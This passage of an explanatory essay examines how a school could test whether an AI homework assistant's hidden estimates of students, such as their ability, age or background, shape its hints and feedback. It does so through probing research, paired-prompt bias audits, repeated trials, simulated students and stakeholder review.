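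1. The first copy reads a conversation and answers multiple-choice questions about the user. The researchers vary the wording and the order of the options, then average the probabilities. This gives a distribution b for each attribute.
2. A small trainable component, A, compresses the first copy's activations at the end of the conversation to a vector of 128 numbers.
3. The second copy gets a question about the user but never sees the conversation. Another trainable component, B, adds the vector to its activations.
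4. Training adjusts A and B to minimise the average of KL(b ‖ b̂), which measures how far the second copy's answers, b̂, are from the first copy's.

The second copy can match the first only if the vector contains the information the first copy's answers depend on. Researchers can then read the vector with probes, or change it and put it back.

Holmov and colleagues tried this on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B with about 58,000 texts, of which 27,000 were real conversations and the rest adversarial prompts. They chose 13 attributes, including demographic ones such as gender and income, as well as emotional state, trust in AI and whether the user reasons simply or in a sophisticated way. The last of these is close to what a tutor would estimate.

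Probes on the 128 numbers predicted the model's answers almost as well as probes on all the activations, scoring within four points of them on a measure that weights rare and common answers equally. The method helped most with steering. In Llama, changing the vector switched the model's answer about an attribute 78% of the time, compared with 21% for steering the activations directly and 13% for a random change of the same size. The advantage over direct steering was 23 points in OLMo and 13 in Qwen.

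Changing one attribute in Llama also switched the answers about the other twelve 37% of the time on average. If a teacher used such a control to change "simple" reasoning to "sophisticated", she might also change what the assistant assumed about the student's income or mood.

The average vector in each model corresponded to a man from Europe with a middle income and good intentions, though only the good intentions came out with high confidence. This default affects students about whom the assistant knows nothing. Holmov and colleagues think the conversations they used probably shaped it, but a school could still usefully check whether its assistant treats these students as adults by default.

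This work partly answers Garg's criticism, because it uses real conversations as well as adversarial prompts and doesn't depend on models playing a type of person. This matters because, in the researchers' tests, probes trained on prompts with an explicit cue about the user scored 98–99% on similar prompts but only 39–43% on natural ones. Part of that drop may come from a change in what counted as the right answer, which was the inserted cue in the first test and the model's own answer in the second.

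But the main comparisons are with random vectors and with the full activations, and neither shows how well a predictor that only counted words would do. It might do well, since the model's answers also depend on the text. The steering results are therefore stronger evidence, but they mostly measure answers to the kind of multiple-choice question used in training. A model that picks "school" over "university" when asked about a user's education may not have used that information when explaining an equation. Holmov and colleagues report that steering also altered stories, film recommendations and refusals of harmful requests, but they don't report how often it changes an ordinary explanation.

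*Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh et al., 2026) describes newer methods that feed the activations to a second language model, which describes them in words or answers questions about them. A teacher could ask such a model, "How old does the assistant take this student to be?" She would then also have to trust the second model's account. The paper also finds that most existing interfaces to model internals are for expert auditors, with few for ordinary users.

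### Present, correct and used

Suppose the supplier gives the school a dashboard that shows an age estimate of "about eleven" for a fourteen-year-old. Before anyone changes the assistant, the school needs to know whether that estimate is present in the assistant, whether it is correct, and whether it affects the replies.

To test whether the user model is present, the supplier could train a classifier on word counts from the same messages and look at the students on whom it and the probe disagree. If the two never disagree, the dashboard may reflect only spelling typical of an eleven-year-old. If the probe better predicts how old the assistant takes students to be, it is probably detecting something the assistant has inferred.

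The school can easily check a student's age and see that "eleven" is wrong. A label such as "frustrated" is harder to check because there is no record to compare it with and the student may not want to discuss it. The label may also be unstable. Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska (2026), in *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?*, had three language models repeatedly assess the same call-centre conversations. Only 31 of 213 measures of the callers' states met their reliability criteria, though some of the others were still useful as averages over many calls. The school might therefore learn from many such labels that Year 9 finds fractions frustrating, but it shouldn't use one evening's label to decide whether a particular student gets a hint.

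The only direct way to find out whether the assistant uses the estimate is to change it, keep the student's message the same and compare the replies. This is simple when the estimate is a readable note. The school sends "3x + 7 = 22" twenty times with the note "new to equations" and twenty times with "has solved several of these". If the assistant gives a hint 17 times with the first note and 6 times with the second, the note affects the replies. If it gives 17 hints with each note, the note isn't affecting how often it gives hints, and correcting it won't help the student.

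When the test changes activations, the supplier should also try random changes of the same size, because a large enough change in any direction may alter a reply. It should keep the change within the range that real students produce, and check whether the assistant's estimates of anything else have changed. The school can't do this through a chat window. It would need either a supplier willing to run the test, or a model with public weights and someone who knows how to probe it.

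## Which steps weaken when the user model is hidden

Suppose the school's assistant keeps giving a student full solutions to equations that she could finish from a hint. In the earlier calculation, completeness had a weight of 1, and the full solution beat the hint on it by 1 to 0.4. The hint has to make up that 0.6 on independence, so the student gets it only if

weight on independence × estimated chance that she finishes from the hint > 0.6

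Her teachers know that the true chance is 0.9. Either of two faults could explain the replies:

| | Weight on independence | Estimate for this student | Product | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-weight assistant | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | Full solution |
| Low-estimate assistant | 1.0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | Full solution |

The low-weight assistant judges the student correctly but gives independence half the weight the teachers wanted, while the low-estimate assistant uses the right weight but underestimates her. If the user model is hidden, the school sees only the full solution and can't tell which error led to it. A trained language model doesn't store the weight and the estimate as two numbers, but its replies can go wrong in either way.

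If the school assumes that the weight is too low and raises it to 1.4, the low-estimate assistant will give her the hint, because 1.4 × 0.45 is 0.63. Her reply is now correct, so the teachers will think they have solved the problem. But the assistant now gives a hint to everyone it rates above about 0.43, including a classmate whom it correctly rates at 0.45. That classmate needs the solution, because she will fail to finish from the hint more often than not.

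### What choices leave open

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a general version of this problem. It describes a person by a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns it into behaviour and contains all her biases and mistakes. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the observed behaviour. Reversing both the reward function and the planner also leaves the behaviour unchanged. For example, someone who wants to win at chess and plays well makes the same moves as someone who wants to lose and is always wrong about how to do it.

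Such explanations can't always be rejected as too complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann show that some absurd ones are among the simplest available, and that the reversed explanation is about as simple as the reasonable one. Watching the person do more tasks doesn't necessarily help, because an observer has to assume something about how sensibly she acts, and her behaviour alone can't justify that assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann's paper is about human preferences, so applying it to an assistant's estimate of a student is an inference, although the proof doesn't depend on who is acting.

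The school could test the assistant on more students. If the assistant underrates only some of them, it will give hints to the others. The low-weight assistant never gives hints, because even a student who is certain to finish adds only 0.5. But if the assistant underestimates every student's ability by half, it behaves exactly like the low-weight assistant with all of them.

Economists have the same difficulty when they study people's choices over time. Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that choices can't reveal both what people want and what they expect unless researchers make assumptions about one of them. By their count, a problem with only two situations and two actions has 11 unknown quantities, but a complete record of behaviour gives only two values from which to estimate them. In one study of professional tennis, for example,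 researchers assumed that servers want to win the game and could then estimate what the servers believed about their chances with each type of serve.

Another approach is to observe the agent under different conditions. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that this can narrow down the reward much further if the reward stays the same and the conditions differ enough, but the result assumes that the agent chooses optimally. Any such inference also needs a correct model of how goals lead to behaviour, as Skalse and Abate (2024) stress in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and the school has no such model of its assistant.

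The school can, however, state the student's ability in the prompt. Suppose the prompt says that she finished 18 of her last 20 equations with a little help. The low-weight assistant still gives the full solution, because it values the hint at only 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The low-estimate assistant now gives the hint, because it values it at 1 × 0.9 = 0.9. The school can then tell whether it has to correct the assistant's weight or its estimate.

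This works only if the assistant accepts the statement. If its estimate moves just a quarter of the way from 0.45 to 0.9, it reaches about 0.56, and the student still gets the full solution. A switch to the hint is good evidence of a low estimate, but if the assistant doesn't switch, either explanation is still possible. The school could then ask the assistant to choose her next exercise. If it picks a harder one after reading the statement, it is using the information, and a low weight becomes more likely. The statement also shouldn't say that she "does well with hints", because the assistant may treat this as a request for one.

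### The six steps in order

No study has measured how much hiding the user model weakens each elicitation step. The assessments below are inferred from what each step needs, except where a measurement is cited.

Choosing stakeholders requires little knowledge of the user model, since a school can list students, teachers and parents without it. But the list may omit groups that only the assistant's behaviour would reveal. *Lost in Translation* (2026) found that people whose prompts were less organised or used a narrower vocabulary received responses with the same weaknesses, although the grammar of the responses stayed fairly good. A school would probably invite students who are new to English but might not think of native speakers who write disorganised messages. It can first test the assistant on different styles of writing, then invite students whose styles get different replies.

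Eliciting values weakens a little more. Without seeing a user model, people can still say what matters to them and what an assistant may assume in general, but they can't react to what it actually assumed about them. The school can show them invented profiles next to real replies, although their answers will then be partly hypothetical.

Hiding the user model does little harm to the school's definitions, except for terms that depend on the user. Even with a good definition of "suits her ability", nobody can check whether the assistant applied it to the right student. The school can replace some hidden conditions with visible ones, such as "she has written an attempt" instead of "she is able to do the step", but this visible condition will miss a student who made her attempt on paper.

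A hidden user model can affect even the terms about the response. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (Abeliuk, Alarcón et al., 2026) cites research which found that a model may state different facts when a question's wording signals the user's social background. Tests written only in teachers' English could therefore miss errors that only some students receive.

Weighting is more vulnerable because anyone who chooses between a hint and a solution has some student in mind. If a teacher prefers the hint for a student who would finish from it nine times out of ten, her choice implies a weight above 0.67, but if she imagined a student who would finish six times out of ten, it implies a weight above 1. Developers who don't record which student she imagined will mix her values with her assumptions. They should state the student's ability in every case they use to set weights. Some uncertainty will remain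 after training. Gaebler and colleagues found that changing selected weights changed behaviour predictably, but they did not test a term that depends on a student's ability.

At the encoding step, developers control what the judge reads, so they can give it a written record of each student. They can't see which cues the assistant learns to use when it has no such record. The assistant may not need a cue that a person would recognise. *DAIQ* (2025) proposes an audit of whether models attribute demographic traits to users who have asked neutral questions. The best substitute for seeing the cues is to give the assistant the same readable record as the judge, though this doesn't stop it from making other inferences.

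Checking and revising depend most on seeing the user model. A teacher who knows the student can tell that the full solution was the wrong reply, but without seeing the user model she can't tell whether to correct the weight given to a value, the definition of that value or the estimate of what the student needs.

| Step | Needs from the user model | What is lost | Best substitute | Loss and basis |
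|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose stakeholders | Which groups the assistant treats differently | Groups that nobody thought to list | Test different writing styles, then invite those affected | Small; differences by style measured, effect on the choice of stakeholders inferred |
| Elicit values | What it has assumed about the participants | Reactions to real assumptions | Invented profiles beside real replies | Small; inferred |
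| Define terms about the response | Nothing, for scoring | Errors that only some users receive | Test the same question in several styles | Smallest; inferred |
| Define user-dependent terms | The student's estimated state | Whether the definition reached the right student | Conditions that a judge can see | Large; inferred |
| Set weights | The state to which each choice applies | Separation of values from assumptions | State the student's ability in every case | Large; effect of weights measured for other terms |
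| Encode | The cues behind each reply | What the assistant infers without a record | The same readable record for judge and assistant | Moderate to large; inferred |
| Check and revise | Whether the weight or the estimate was wrong | The diagnosis, and so the right repair | Paired prompts, repeated tasks, outcomes and stakeholder review | Largest; effects of stated facts measured, diagnosis inferred |

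The assessment mostly supports the expected order, in which checking and revising suffer most, weighting and user-dependent terms next, and terms about the response least. But the school can still detect many bad replies during checking, and has more trouble finding their cause. The order could also change with the method. If developers use a reward model that returns only a total score, they can't read the weights either, and encoding could suffer as much as checking.

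Researchers could test the order directly by building some assistants with a known fault in the weight and others with a known fault in the user estimate, then asking two teams to find the faults. Only one team would have access to the user models. The difference in how often the teams chose the right repair would measure how much hiding the user models weakens the last step.

### Changing one stated fact

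The most developed substitute is the paired-prompt audit, in which researchers send the same request twice, changing one fact about the user. Gaebler and colleagues used a similar comparison in their rubric to score flattery. In an audit, researchers apply the comparison to the finished system and don't need access to its activations.

*Marked Pedagogies* (Tan, Phalen and Demszky, 2026) reports such an audit of feedback on school essays. The study used 600 persuasive essays by eighth-grade students, half of them letters to a principal about compulsory community service and half about a landform on Mars. Four models, including GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, were asked to comment on each essay as a middle school English teacher. The study then repeated the request with an added sentence, such as "The student has an English language learner designation."

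For each description, they found the 20 words that most distinguished the feedback and calculated what share of the feedback those words made up, leaving out common words and words about the essay topic.

| Added description | Some of the distinguishing words | Share with no description | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English language learner | formal, spelling, verb | 4.9% | +3.8 points (+78%) |
| Has a learning disability | try, help, shorter | 3.3% | +3.3 points (+102%) |
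| Doesn't meet academic standards | should, spelling, unclear | 10.6% | +2.4 points (+22%) |
| Exceeds academic standards | the same words as the row above | 10.6% | −4.3 points (−40%) |
| Unmotivated | let's, great, love | 5.8% | +4.3 points (+74%) |
| Black | powerful, systemic, experience | 1.0% | +1.9 points (+180%) |

The essays were identical, but students who supposedly exceeded standards more often got feedback from the models on strengthening and expanding their arguments, while the others got feedback on checking their spelling. The school has reason to worry, because a student whom the assistant underrates may never get the comments that would help her improve.

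The percentages probably overstate the effect. Tan and colleagues chose the words because they distinguished the feedback, then measured how often those words occurred in the same feedback. This makes some increase almost certain for English learners and students with learning disabilities. Choosing the words from 300 of the essays and measuring them in the other 300 would be better. The study measured only wording, so it can't show whether any student would have learned less.

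The audit also does not separate the weight a model gives a criterion from its estimate of the user. A model may comment on an English learner's grammar because it predicts more mistakes, or because it gives grammar more weight for her. To distinguish the two, the school would need a further test that stated her actual level of grammar in both prompts.

Stated facts can also have more or less influence than the cues in ordinary messages. Tan and colleagues found smaller and less consistent effects when they gave only a name associated with a race or gender. By contrast, *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (2025) found that changing "he" to "she" inside an essay shifted some models' feedback by a small to medium amount, while the effect of stating gender explicitly varied by model. Some models may have learned to ignore such statements. If an assistant ignores what the school says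 about a student, an audit that finds no bias from those statements is little evidence of how the assistant treats students whose messages reveal the same thing.

For this reason, Abeliuk and colleagues added Chilean names associated with a gender and social status to Spanish requests for advice in nine areas, and sent them to three models. The overall differences were small and mostly not significant. The clearest were in employment, where GPT-4o mini responded more positively to people with high-status names (d = 0.48) and Qwen-2.5 responded more positively to people with low-status names (d = −0.37). A newer Qwen model showed no significant difference in tone. The researchers didn't correct for the number of comparisons across all areas, models and measures, so some of these results may be due to chance. Still, the opposite results for GPT-4o mini and Qwen-2.5 are a good reason to repeat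 an audit whenever the supplier changes the model.

An audit can also miss unequal treatment if it only checks for refusals. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) sent 30 career-advice prompts for each of several stated identities and found no refusals, but the models' tone varied with the identity. For a homework assistant, the useful measures are whether the reply gives away the step being practised, how hard the next exercise is, and whether a more capable student gets the chance to do more. *MMTutorBench* (2025) includes a test of this type, which pairs each maths problem with one of two student profiles and asks a judge whether the explanation suits the profile.

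### Repeating tasks and following students

Comparing one reply from each version shows little, because the same prompt can produce a hint once and a solution the next time. Twenty runs of each version will usually detect a change in the share of hints from 50% to 90%. To detect a change from 50% to 60% as reliably, the school would need nearly 400 runs of each. Software can easily run them, but somebody has to check that the judge classifies the replies correctly.

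Repetition can also provide evidence about information the school never stated. Li and colleagues found that a personalised assistant's visible choices reveal some of what it retains about a user but leave other claims undecided, so the school should allow "undecided" as a result. If a student gets simple explanations all month, the assistant may have recorded that she struggles, or it may explain things simply to everyone.

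Some tasks should change as the student improves. *Evaluating Feedback Focus and Pedagogical Adaptivity in LLM-Generated Feedback on Student Writing* (2026) compared six models with an expert teacher across three writing courses. The teacher's use of five types of feedback changed significantly between drafts. The best model changed its use of three, and some models changed none. The school could make the same comparison by giving the assistant a student's first, third and tenth attempts at a type of equation. If its replies don't change, it may have failed to detect her progress, or detected it and given it no weight.

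Long-term outcomes are a better check on whether the assistant serves the values people asked for. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which an unrestricted chatbot reduced how much maths high school students learned. A version that gave hints removed the loss, but its users learned no more than students who practised with a textbook and notes. A teacher reading the hints might well have expected a benefit. In a separate two-year trial in 18 middle schools, nearly every student tried the AI tutor Khanmigo, but the median student messaged it on only a third of practice days.

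Those results show how hard it is to trace an outcome back to its cause. If marks don't improve, the assistant may have misjudged the students, given independence too little weight, or written good hints that nobody asked for. Research on AI tutors seldom examines these parts together. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026) codes studies by whether they model the learner's state explicitly, adapt their teaching to it and measure an outcome. Among ten of the studies it lists, only one both modelled the learner's state explicitly and adapted to it, and that study measured no outcome. Five measured an outcome but had no explicit model of the learner.

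The school could make its own outcome test more informative by finding exercises similar to those the assistant fully solved and giving the same students only a hint in class. If nine in ten students finish, the assistant should have given more hints. The school can then state what the students can do in a paired prompt to find out why the assistant didn't give more hints.

### Simulated students

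Real students won't sit through hundreds of tests, and asking a weak student to fail repeatedly would be unkind. Developers can instead have a language model play the student, which also lets them specify her ability exactly. *AdaTutor* (2026) gives each simulated maths student a list of the capabilities she has mastered, has not mastered or misunderstands. A judge checks whether she behaves consistently with the list. For example, a student who hasn't mastered a method must stop before using it, and one with a misconception should use the wrong method until the tutor corrects her.

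This check catches a simulated beginner who suddenly solves the equation, but it misses changes in traits that nobody listed. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether changing one trait of a simulated user leaves unrelated choices unchanged. In one example, they changed the user's attitude to risk and asked which colour of phone case she would choose.

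In 477 artificial decision problems, the unrelated choice counted as having shifted if its probabilities changed by more than 15 percentage points. This happened in at most 3.6% of the problems when the prompt gave the user a definite preference, such as muted colours, but in 37.7% to 76.3% of them, depending on the model, when the prompt said that she had no preference. The models could correctly report that she had no preference and still choose as if she had one.

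In simulated investment decisions, irrelevant colour labels on the brochures changed the estimated effect of the user's attitude to risk by 25.5 percentage points. Giving every simulated user a definite colour preference only partly solves the problem. It sometimes weakened the effect of the trait under study, and it is unrealistic because many people don't mind what colour a phone case is.

Suppose the school simulates a strong student and a weak one, and specifies that neither has a preference about the length of replies. The weak student might still start asking for shorter ones. The assistant would then give her more worked answers, and the school might conclude that the assistant underrates weak students when it was only doing what she asked. The school can avoid this particular mistake by sending fixed messages from real diaries instead of letting the simulated student write them, but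 then it can't test a whole conversation.

More detail won't necessarily make simulated people more realistic. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) found that giving models all the demographic attributes at once substantially reduced their agreement with human raters on a sentiment task. Simulated students can help the school find replies worth investigating, but real students should confirm any fault before the school changes a weight.

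### Taking behaviour back to stakeholders

An audit can show that the assistant treats two students differently, but not whether it should. Abeliuk and colleagues acknowledge that current methods for reducing bias can't distinguish unfair differences from appropriate adaptation, and they recommend involving affected communities in choosing what to test and interpreting the results. Their own audit did not try this, and four of the five people who checked a sample of its ratings were among the researchers.

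OpenAI didn't take its proposed changes back to the people whose choices had inspired them, and doing so seems to be the least tested of the substitutes. It is also the closest to the purpose of elicitation. The school can show teachers and students two replies to the same equation and ask which student each would suit. It can then reveal how the prompt described the student in each case and ask whether the difference between the replies is acceptable. People might accept simpler hints for a student who says she is new to equations but object to the same hints for a student who differs only in that she is learning English.

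Stakeholders may need help reading the replies. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), people rated the accuracy of a false statement before and after reading a model's response to it. Most of the ways models objected did not reliably make clear to readers that the statement was false, partly because the objections were indirect or mixed with agreement. A parent who reads a long, friendly worked solution may similarly miss that it left her daughter nothing to do. The school should put the replies side by side and ask a specific question, such as "Which step is left for the student?"

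Stakeholders who see only behaviour will describe the fault that way. If they say "she should have got a hint", they are right about that case, but the school still has to find out whether the weight or the estimate of her ability caused the fault. It should run the test with her ability stated before it reopens the negotiation over weights. Otherwise, students and teachers could end up renegotiating a weight that was already correct.

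### Is behaviour all that matters?

Someone could reasonably reply that the school doesn't need to look inside the assistant, because students receive only its replies, not its estimates of them. What the assistant inferred about a student doesn't matter if she gets the right help, and if she doesn't, the school can keep adjusting the assistant until she does. Inspection is also unreliable, since a probe may detect the student's wording rather than anything the assistant uses.

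This argument is strong for the students and situations the school has tested, but weaker for the rest. Rawat and Rust show that two reward functions can fit all the behaviour observed so far and still predict different behaviour when conditions change. In their example, Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax had varied so little that records of past purchases were a poor guide to what people would do if it fell, so economists had to estimate what car owners wanted before they could predict the effects.

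At the school, an assistant that estimates every student's ability at half its true level behaves just like one that gives independence half its proper weight. Suppose the school then connects both assistants to its class records, so that both estimate ability correctly. The first starts giving a student hints, while the second keeps giving her solutions. Testing them on ordinary messages before the change would not have revealed this difference, no matter how many students the test included. Telling both assistants the student's ability would have revealed it, because that gives them the same information as the records.

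Behavioural tests can therefore replace much of the inspection, if the school can think of the changes that matter. But the number of possible tests grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no facts about a student produce 1,024 profiles, and running 50 exercises 20 times with each profile would generate about a million replies. The school can probably cover its own year groups well by testing the most common profiles and watching results during the term. A supplier with millions of unknown users can't be nearly as confident, and nor can the school when a student has unusual difficulties.

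Even an imperfect view of the user model would be useful in those cases, because it could suggest which facts to state in the next test.
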